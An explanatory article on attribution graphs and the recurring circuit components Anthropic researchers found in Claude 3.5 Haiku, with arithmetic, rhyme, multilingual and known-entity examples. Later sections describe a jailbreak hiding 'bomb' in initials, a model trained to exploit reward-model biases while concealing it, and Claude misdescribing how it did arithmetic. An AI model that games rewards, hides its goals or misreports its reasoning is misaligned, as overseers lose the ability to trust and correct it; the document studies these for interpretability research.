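# Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues on recurring circuit components in attribution graphs

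## What attribution graphs are and where the list of common components comes from

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to get from a prompt to one word, or part of a word, of its answer. Its nodes represent pieces of information inside the model, and its arrows show how strongly each piece increased or decreased the activity of others. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic presented the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings.

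While tracing many prompts, the researchers noticed that the same structures recurred, and they listed ten of them near the end of the second paper. Most of the ten are hard to understand without some idea of how a graph is built.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters, and produces one new token at a time. For each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position separately, using large collections of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called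 a logit, for every token that might come next.

Researchers had fair success explaining image models by looking at what each neuron responds to, and found neurons that detect curves or edges. This is harder in language models because most of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

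Ameisen explained why individual neurons are hard to interpret in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, a podcast interview published in June 2025. He said that an image model needs only so many curve detectors, while a language model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, including colours, hours of the day, cities and the streets in every city. Two neurons can represent five concepts if each concept has its own direction in the plane, like the spokes of a wheel. But then no neuron corresponds to a single concept, so a researcher learns very little by looking at neurons one by one.

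### From the model to the graph

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP neurons with units that are easier to interpret, called features. These belong to a second network, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which they train to imitate the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If its input exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The CLT is trained to bring the features' combined output at each layer close to the real MLP's output while keeping only a few features active at a time. This sparsity makes features easier to interpret, because a unit that is rarely active often stands for something recognisable, such as a particular word, a sentiment or a step in a plan.

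The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active per token, and the reconstruction of the MLP outputs had a normalised error of 21.7%. Researchers do not specify the features' concepts in advance, but name the features afterwards, mostly by reading the passages of text on which each one is active. In the Latent Space interview, Ameisen showed a feature the team had labelled "say habit". It was active just before the word "habit" in example after example, and it made the token "hab" more likely.

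The imitation is too rough to replace the model on its own. When the team ran a small 18-layer research model with CLT features in place of all its MLPs, even the largest CLT led to the same next token as the original model on only 50% of the test prompts. The test set was fairly hard, since the team had left out tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which hold whatever the CLT failed to reproduce at a given layer and position. They also freeze two quantities at their values in the original model on that prompt: the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the denominators that the model uses to rescale, or normalise, the residual stream.

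The resulting "local replacement model" has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original model on that one prompt. Because it is built to match, the match is not evidence that the two models arrive at the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Error nodes also leave gaps in the explanation, because they feed into other nodes but no nodes feed into them, and no one can interpret them.

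Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a single multiplication:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here s is the source feature and t the target. The term a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt. The weight w(s→t) is how far one unit of that activity pushes the target, summed over all the direct routes between them, whether along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. The product A(s→t) is the edge, the arrow in the graph. A feature's input before its threshold is then the sum of its incoming edges:

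h(t) = Σ A(s→t), over all nodes s that feed t

In an invented example, a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, and its weight to a feature for "say something starting with D" is 0.5, so the edge is 2. If the only other edge into the target is −0.5, the target's input is 1.5, and the target is active if its threshold is below 1.5. Activations are never negative, so the sign of an edge between features comes from the weight. A positive edge promotes the target, and a negative edge suppresses it.

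A graph contains active features, error nodes, the tokens of the prompt and the most likely output tokens. It shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it, because the researchers took the attention patterns as given.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. An algorithm scores every node by its direct and indirect influence on the output, keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of that influence, and then prunes the edges between them. The default settings leave about ten times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, but the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. How much to prune is a matter of judgement. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. The default setting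 left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, the team also tagged some nodes of interest by hand so that the algorithm would not remove them.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates, so the researchers merge features with related meanings and similar roles into supernodes. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three promote the same later features, so the researchers drew them as one box. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed, so the simplified diagrams in both papers depend on a good deal of manual sorting.

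### Testing a graph on the real model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers run the original model, change the activation of a chosen group of features, and measure the effect on other features and the output. In the acronym case, they set the "Digital" features to the negative of their normal value, and in a separate run they did the same to the "Analytics" features. Each change weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicted. Lindsey and colleagues open their paper with a similar test, in which swapping "Texas" features for "California" ones changed the model's answer about the capital of the state containing Dallas from Austin to Sacramento. They settled their labels and groupings before measuring any such effects, so the results could not influence those choices.

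These interventions are a weaker check than they may seem. Suppose a graph shows feature A promoting B, B promoting C, and C promoting an output token. The researchers keep attention fixed and impose the change over a chosen range of layers, so inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically. The real test is whether C and the output token are also affected, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output.

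In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a useful source of hypotheses, but any single arrow still needs to be tested.

### Global weights

An attribution graph applies to only one prompt. Global weights are meant to estimate how strongly features affect one another across prompts. The simplest version keeps only the part of w(s→t) that runs directly through the residual stream, because that part is the same for every input. To compute it, researchers add up everything the source feature writes between its own layer and the target's, then take the inner product with the direction the target reads. Multiplying the result by the source's activation on a given prompt gives the residual-stream part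 of the edge in that prompt's graph, and the rest of the edge comes from paths through attention.

Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that has no effect, a problem called interference. One remedy is to look only at features from a narrow domain, which gave Ameisen and colleagues a readable picture of two-digit addition. Another is to rescale each weight by how strongly the two features are active together across a large body of text. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are seldom active together, so this rescaling can discard a real connection along with the noise.

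### The ten observations and their standing

Lindsey and colleagues used the CLT with 30 million features to study, among other things, how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, writes rhymes, suggests diagnoses and refuses harmful requests. After the case studies comes a section called "Commonly Observed Circuit Components and Structure". It has ten headed observations:

- Input, abstract and output features: paths start at features for tokens, pass through concepts and end at features for what to say next.
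- Convergent paths and shortcuts: one node often reaches another by several routes of different lengths.
- Features "smeared" across token positions: the same feature is active on many neighbouring tokens.
- Long-range connections: edges can skip layers.
- A special role for special tokens: new-line tokens and punctuation sometimes hold important information.
- "Default" circuits: some circuits are active unless contrary evidence suppresses them.
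- Attention often does its work early: earlier token positions tend to matter only in the earlier layers.
- Context-dependent roles of multifaceted features: different parts of a feature's meaning count on different prompts.
- Confidence reduction features?: some late features make the likely next token less likely (the question mark is in the original).
- "Boring" circuits: much of a graph does obvious work, such as registering that a prompt is about numbers.

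Positive and negative effects ("boost" and "suppress") appear throughout the list rather than under their own headings. Examples include the suppression that switches off a default circuit and the output features that promote a token. Parallel mechanisms, which are different computations that run side by side and cooperate or compete over the output, also have no entry. The authors discuss them later in the paper and call them "the rule, not the exception".

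The ten entries read like field notes, with frequencies given as "in most prompts", "in many cases" or "in several instances" rather than as counts. They also set no criteria, such as how strong a direct edge must be to qualify as a shortcut.

The choice of prompts matters even more. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to pin down. The cases they present are successes, which they call a biased sample and offer as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. "Commonly observed" therefore means common in the graphs that one team could interpret with one tool. We can't tell from the list whether the prompts on which the method failed involve the same structures or quite different ones.

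The list is joint work, with Jack Lindsey as the paper's lead contributor and Ameisen as one of seven core contributors. Ameisen is listed first among the eight core contributors to *Circuit Tracing*, which is why podcast hosts introduce him as its lead author. He discussed both papers in April 2025 in TWIML AI's *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, and again in the June interview with Latent Space, where he pointed listeners to the paper's list of "consistent patterns" and explained its first entry, on input, abstract and output features. He also described parallel circuits as a recurring "motif", though the paper's list doesn't include them.

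## Where features sit in a graph, and the shortcuts between them

The first entry on the list sorts features by what makes them easiest to understand. An input feature is easiest to understand from the tokens the model has just read, such as the word "capital", and an output feature from the tokens it makes more or less likely. An abstract feature stands for a concept or a computation, and neither the last word nor the next one explains it well. In most graphs, the input features sit in the early layers, the output features in the late layers and the abstract features in between.

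Input, abstract and output features all appear in the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", which makes them input features. Another feature is active on phrases meaning "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian, so it represents the idea rather than a particular word. The "Texas" features are also abstract. The word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt, and these features respond to a variety of Texan subjects rather than to one city. The "say a capital" and "say Austin" features are near the output. One of the "say a capital" features promotes the names of various US state capitals.

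Sorting features this way takes judgement. The researchers treated one "say Austin" feature as an output feature because the token it promotes most is "Austin", which is what matters on this prompt. Someone who read only the passages it is active on, which are about landmarks in central Texas, would probably call it abstract. The promoted tokens can also mislead. One "say a capital" feature promotes unrelated tokens, and the team recognised it because it is often active just before the name of a country's capital.

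In the Latent Space interview, Ameisen compared the features nearest the output to motor neurons. A "say Austin" feature carries out something already decided, just as someone who has decided to drink water only has to grab the bottle. He compared the features nearest the input, which detect that a certain word has just appeared, to sensory neurons. He said the interesting representations are in the middle.

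### Features shared across languages

If the middle features stand for concepts rather than words, many of them should be active whatever language the text is in. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on paragraphs about a wide range of topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. For each layer, they listed the features that were active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation, and computed:

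overlap = features active in both texts ÷ features active in at least one of them

In an invented example, an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 100 features in some layer, and 40 of those features are shared. Together the paragraphs activate 160 distinct features, so the overlap is 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also computed a baseline overlap from unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

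The overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and peaked in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the 18-layer research model, especially when one of the two languages was Chinese. Both models shared more between English and French, and the gap between the models was smaller for that pair. Ameisen suggested to Latent Space that this sharing might partly explain why larger models are more capable, since a model that has learned the concept of heat does not need to learn it again for French. Two models are weak evidence for this, and their features come from separately trained transcoders, which could account for some of the difference.

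A feature can be active in several languages but contribute little to the answer in some of them. For the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is' and its French and Chinese versions, the team grouped 27 features as multilingual. Twenty of them were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs.

There is better evidence that the shared features affect the model's output. On three other translated prompts, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold, the Lindsey team found that the key multilingual features made up 0.8–2.6% of the nodes, while 10–58% of the paths ran through them. The researchers also replaced the "antonym" features in all three versions of the "small" prompt with "synonym" features from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym in the right language each time, such as "little" in English and "minuscule"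 in French. They set the synonym features to six times their usual activation, though about four times was enough for the effect to appear in every language. English still has an advantage near the output, where it acts as something like a default.

### Convergent paths and shortcuts

The graph for the Dallas prompt has more routes than the simple chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The "Dallas" features promote the "Texas" features, while the "capital" features promote the "say a capital" features. Both "Texas" and "say a capital" then promote the output "Austin", directly and through the "say Austin" features. Routes like these, which start at the same node and end at the same node, are convergent paths. Another edge runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas". A direct route like this, which skips the intermediate steps of a longer one, is a shortcut.

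Some invented numbers show how the routes add up. Suppose the "Texas" features have an activation of 4 and a direct weight of 0.1 to the output "Austin":

- Direct effect: 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.
- Indirect effect: "Texas" supplies 2.0 of the 2.5 input to "say Austin", whose weight to the output is 0.6. The part that comes from "Texas" is therefore 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Together the two routes add 1.6 to the score for "Austin", three quarters of it through "say Austin". But removing "Texas" could lower the score by more than 1.6. If "say Austin" has a threshold of 1, the remaining input of 0.5 is too small to activate it, so the score loses its whole contribution of 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 as well as the direct 0.4, a total of 1.9. Edges divide up the score the model actually produced, and they don't always predict the effect of an intervention.

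Lindsey and colleagues compare this arrangement to what the biologist Uri Alon calls a coherent feedforward loop. *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, by Mangan and Alon, describes a pattern of three genes in which one regulator acts on a second and both act on a target. Each effect can be activating or repressing, which gives eight types of loop. A loop is coherent if the direct effect on the target has the same sign as the overall effect of the indirect path, where two repressions in a row count as an activation. With "Texas" as the first regulator, "say Austin" as the second and the output "Austin" as the target, all three effects are positive, so the loop is coherent.

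The analogy describes the shape well, but it doesn't show that the shape is more common than chance would predict. Biologists usually call a pattern a motif when it occurs more often than it would in comparable random networks, and the list of common components doesn't include that comparison. A pruned graph can have tens of thousands of edges among a few hundred nodes, so many three-node loops would occur by chance.

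### Does the shortcut undermine two-step reasoning?

The model could have simply memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and the "Texas" features could be a by-product. If so, changing those features should not change the answer.

The researchers first inhibited one group of features at a time, setting it to −2 times its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The model's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the team inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore works out which state is meant and that it should name a capital at least partly separately. But inhibiting "Dallas" blocks both the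 long route and the shortcut, so it cannot settle the sceptic's objection.

The swap from "Texas" to "California" is more useful here because it leaves the "Dallas" features in place. Lindsey's team repeated it with four other places. Each time, they set the "Texas" features to −2 times their normal activation and added features from a prompt about a different city. Without these changes, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%.

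| Features added in place of "Texas" | City in the other prompt | Strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The answer changed every time, although the prompt still contained "Dallas". That is hard to explain if "Texas" is a by-product, and Ameisen made the same argument in the interview. The shortcut shows only that something besides the two-step route also influences the answer. The score for "Austin" is a sum, so a memorised association can add to the result of a two-step computation without replacing it. Refuting two-step reasoning would require changing the intermediate step and finding that the answer stayed the same.

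We can't tell from the swaps how much each route contributes on the unmodified prompt, because the changes are much stronger than anything the prompt itself produces. Swaps to places that are not US states required a strength of 8×, and the researchers suspect that the features for these places fit less naturally into a circuit already processing US states.

### Long-range edges

A direct edge can span many layers, as long as no other feature lies between its two ends. The residual stream allows such edges with any kind of transcoder, but they are more prominent with a cross-layer transcoder because its features write directly to later layers. In an extreme case, first-layer features for the "=" sign directly promote "simple" numbers, such as small numbers and multiples of 100, as the answer to an arithmetic problem.

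Ameisen and colleagues compared path lengths in graphs built with their cross-layer transcoder and with per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to a single layer. To weigh paths of different lengths, they ignored the signs of the edges (or dropped the negative ones) and scaled each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, A² adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. For one prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path length from the prompt to the output was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Both sets of transcoders had 10 million features.

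Much of the saving comes from chains of similar features that activate one another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made entirely of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, and one missing feature is less likely to break the path. But it can hide steps that the model actually takes. In the per-layer graph, the "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature and the two concepts then reinforce each other, but the cross-layer graph shows none of this.

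A short path in a graph may represent a longer one in the model. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin", for example, could be a memorised association or several steps that the transcoder has compressed into one edge, and we can't tell which from the edge alone.

### Where information sits in the text

A graph also shows the token position at which each feature is active. When a feature is "smeared" across neighbouring tokens, each occurrence is a separate node and could have its own role. Lindsey and colleagues found, however, that these repeated nodes typically had similar incoming and outgoing edges. The researchers take this to mean that some features maintain a steady record of the context.

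Pruned graphs also "often (though not always)" have the same overall shape. The last token of the prompt has nodes in every layer, while earlier tokens have nodes only in the earlier layers. A late-layer feature on an earlier token can affect the answer only if attention carries its output to the last position in a still later layer. The absence of such features after pruning suggests that attention fetched the relevant information early and that the model did most of the remaining computation at the last position.

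Attention sometimes draws on new-lines or punctuation marks, which have little meaning of their own. In chats with Claude 3.5 Haiku, "harmful request" features are often active on the new-lines between the user's message and the label that introduces the assistant's reply. Other researchers had earlier found that attention heads involved in judging sentiment relied on information stored at commas, and that the full stop after a news headline held information about time. One plausible reason is that each position can draw only on the tokens before it, so a whole clause or line is first available at its end.

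The most closely studied example is a rhyming couplet. The team gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a word that fitted the rhyme and the sense only at the end of that line. Features active on "it" promoted features for the rhyming sound, which promoted features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features then promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

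The Lindsey team then changed these features at the newline and measured the effect on the last word. With the line fixed up to "His hunger was like a starving", the model normally gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features raised "habit" to 95%. Suppressing the rhyme features instead made "jaguar" (35%) and "cobra" (21%) the top choices, which are still animals but don't rhyme.

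The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at one token after another. The model became more likely to end with "green" only when they did this at the new-line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere could have had little effect. But the added "green" feature also had no effect at the other positions, which is stronger evidence that the model retrieves the planned word from the new-line.

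The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features on the new-line token promote features for comparisons such as "like a". When the team suppressed "rabbit" after "His hunger was", the model continued with "a powerful habit". They also had the model write the whole second line 500 times. Without intervention, 34% of the lines ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit", so the model was not committed to a single ending. With "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed and "green" added, 73% ended in "green".

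To test whether this worked beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This shows that the model will often write towards an injected word, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans a word without intervention. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have been planning, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

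## Parallel mechanisms, default circuits and suppression

The "Texas" features raise the score for "Austin" by several convergent paths, but every path carries the same information, that the state is Texas. Parallel mechanisms, which Lindsey and colleagues found in almost every prompt, are instead different computations within one forward pass, the single trip through the model's layers that produces a token. Their results can support the same answer or different ones, and when they differ, the output depends on which mechanism is stronger.

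### Cooperation in arithmetic and recall

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". One path in the graph estimates the size of the sum, running from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles only the last digits, running from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. There is also a path of intermediate precision. Neither the estimate nor the last digit is enough alone. But if the estimate narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the only candidate ending in 5 would be 95.

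In the middle of each path are what the researchers call lookup table features, which respond to a combination of two inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The model can't skip this step, because a feature's input is a sum. Suppose one feature read the two numbers directly and was active whenever they added up to 5. Write h(1,4) for its input on 1+4, which is a contribution from the 1 plus a contribution from the 4. Then:

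h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for 1+4 and 2+3 use the same four contributions as the totals for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must therefore also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which don't make 5. Features for particular combinations avoid this problem, and later features can combine all those that give the same sum.

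Interventions confirmed that the two paths are largely independent. When the team inhibited the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened, while the "sum near 92" features stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. The model may not have simply replaced the 6 with a 9, though, because inhibiting "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest. Inhibiting the size features weakened the estimate but did not change the last digit.

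When asked how it got its answer, Claude did not mention any of this. It described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens. But the graph for that answer contained the same parallel paths as before.

Two paths also favour "basketball" when the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays. One depends on features for Jordan, and the other starts from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general. In the 18-layer research model, the general path promotes both "football" and "basketball", while the Jordan path promotes "basketball" and suppresses "football". Inhibiting either group of features, "sport" or "Michael Jordan", had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group.

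These interventions matter because a graph can make one computation look like several. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small artificial model whose true circuit the researchers knew. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this model could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and common methods of enforcing sparsity encouraged this. Several short paths into the same output are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms until someone has changed one and found the others largely unaffected.

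### Competition

In one of the medical cases, the patient was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen. The model had to name one more symptom to ask about. It activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and at the same time features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. It answered "visual disturbances", a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, the alternative diagnosis, which was already active, took over, and the top answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

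Competition can also determine whether the model answers at all. Lindsey's team studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. Claude spelled out the word and began to comply, then started its second sentence with "However" and refused. Features for harmful requests and for the beginning of a sentence promoted "However", while a second, competing group of refusal features suppressed it and promoted "I", the usual first word of a direct refusal.

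Ameisen thinks that close competition between circuits causes some ordinary mistakes. He told Latent Space that models sometimes get stuck because a wrong circuit has "barely edged out" the right one in its effect on the output. For example, if a user says that three times four is 26 and then asks for three times four plus eight, one circuit computes 12 while another copies 26 from the text. He suggested that the well-known mistake of calling 9.11 larger than 9.8 has the same cause, but added that the team hadn't looked at it.

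Some invented numbers show how little the wrong circuit would need to win by. A model turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the right circuit gives "9.8" a score of 2.0, the wrong one gives "9.11" a score of 2.2, and no other answer is in play, then:

P("9.11") = e^2.2 ÷ (e^2.2 + e^2.0) ≈ 0.55

The model would be wrong 55% of the time if it sampled its answer, and every time if it always took the most likely token. An error alone doesn't show that a correct computation was running alongside it, so testing Ameisen's guess would require finding both circuits and showing that weakening the wrong one restores the right answer.

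### The "can't answer" default

The best-documented default circuit helps decide whether Claude answers a question or says it doesn't know. It is active in chats unless contrary evidence suppresses it.

Michael Batkin is a made-up name. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. In a chat, where the model takes the role of the Assistant, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Developers train the Assistant not to guess in such cases.

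In the graph for the apology, features related to sports push the model to name a sport, but "can't answer" features outweigh them. Features that are active in almost any chat with the Assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, add to this activation. The "can't answer" features are therefore on by default.

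For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model answers "Basketball".

The same mechanism can fail. When the team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active here, more weakly but still enough to suppress the "can't answer" features. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, the model activated none of the "known answer" features and said it couldn't name one.

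The table shows the first three cases with invented numbers, treating the "can't answer" features as one feature that is active when its total input is above zero.

| Name in the question | Input from Assistant features | Input from "unknown name" features | Input from "known" features | Total | "Can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Active |
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 0 | −5 | −2 | Off |
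| Andrej Karpathy | 3 | 0 | −3.5 | −0.5 | Off |

Karpathy's name suppresses the default circuit less than Jordan's does, but still enough to switch it off. This suppression does not depend on whether the model can name one of his papers.

In O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, a podcast interview, Ameisen called this a split mechanism: one part of the model classifies a person as known or unknown, and if that part is wrong, the model makes claims about them anyway. TWIML AI likewise summarised his account as separate circuits for recognition and recall. He compared it to being sure you know an actor's name but being unable to recall it. A person would usually say so, but the models sometimes don't stop early enough. He also said that researchers can see inside the model that it treats the person as known, but can't yet tell whether the claims that follow are true or hallucinated.

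Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about calling this self-knowledge. The circuit distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and familiarity only roughly predicts what the model can recall.

### Testing the default circuit

If the account is right, activating the "known" features for an unknown person should make the model guess. When the researchers did this on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. On the Batson prompt, the same change produced an invented answer, and stronger activation increased the effect. Inhibiting the "known answer" features for Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". On the Karpathy prompt, strongly inhibiting the "known" features made the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined to answer.

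Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt should push the model towards "can't answer", but contrary to prediction, this was not enough to make it refuse. The "known answer" features may have kept the default off. With the invented numbers above, adding the 1 from "unknown name" brings Jordan's total to −1, still below the threshold. But the researchers also needed changes that were large compared with the features' normal activations to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

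In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues had already found some support for it. They used sparse autoencoders, a related method of splitting a model's activity into features, to identify features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Changing those features could make a model refuse or hallucinate. Lindsey's team added an account of what activates such features and what they affect next.

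A later steering study again used Gemma 2 2B, with the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The experimenter took 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. Adding them at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer, but at five times their normal strength the probability fell to 1.6%.

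This result is weak evidence about the default circuit. The model was a base model, not trained to decline as an assistant is, so there was no refusal to override. The thousands of Jordan-only features probably include some about basketball, in which case the experiment supplied the answer along with the recognition. Removing the features from the Jordan prompt weakened the prediction of "basketball" about as much as removing the same number of random features.

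### Why suppressed features are hard to find

The model answers the Jordan prompt partly because its "can't answer" features are inactive. An attribution graph shows only active features by default, so these features are missing from it. Researchers who suspect that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph and see what suppressed it, but it is hard to choose which of the millions of inactive features to check.

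The team solved this by comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts and focusing on features active on at least one of them. This method requires a well-chosen contrasting prompt, and therefore some idea of what else the model might have done. One proposal is to automate the search by removing active features one at a time and seeing which inactive ones switch on.

The jailbreak prompt posed the same problem. After Claude had written "BOMB", the graphs for its next few words contained no strong path towards refusal and didn't show why. The researchers had to compare the prompt with a plain request for bomb-making instructions. Two features that might be related to harmful requests or refusals were active on "BOMB", but at only about 30% and 10% of their maximum activation on the plain request. When the researchers strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, the model could refuse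 immediately. It had apparently represented the subject without connecting it to the request for instructions.

### A hidden goal that is always on

Another feature that is on by default comes from a model that Marks and colleagues trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and it learned to exploit those biases. Its training also discouraged it from mentioning this.

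Lindsey's team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found a feature that represented the reward-model biases. They gave the model 100 short questions or statements formatted as chats with the Assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. When they presented the same text without the chat format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. The transcoder's training data contained no chats, so the pattern can't have come from the transcoder learning to associate the feature with them.

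Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active in 19% to 100% of the chats and in at most 3% of the controls.

These bias features led the model to add irrelevant civic advice to its answer when a user asked about top law schools. In 50 samples, 42% told the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime, and 56% encouraged the user to vote. Inhibiting the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. The features were active in every chat, but they produced this advice only in combination with features related to law.

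This case matches only half of the definition of a default circuit. The chat format reliably switches the main feature on, but the study doesn't identify any evidence that switches it off, whereas Jordan's name switches off the "can't answer" feature.

The same model also shows parallel mechanisms. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients promoted "chocolate" more strongly, which suggests that training had also produced a direct tendency to mention chocolate wherever recipes came up. Inhibiting the bias features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

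### Suppression near the output

A negative edge can raise an answer's score by suppressing a feature that would lower it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, features that detect an English opening quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features. They act mainly by suppressing other features that would lower the score of "large" and raise the scores of its equivalents in other languages. English is the model's default output in the sense that the multilingual features tend to promote English words more directly, while words in other languages depend more on features for saying a word in that particular language.

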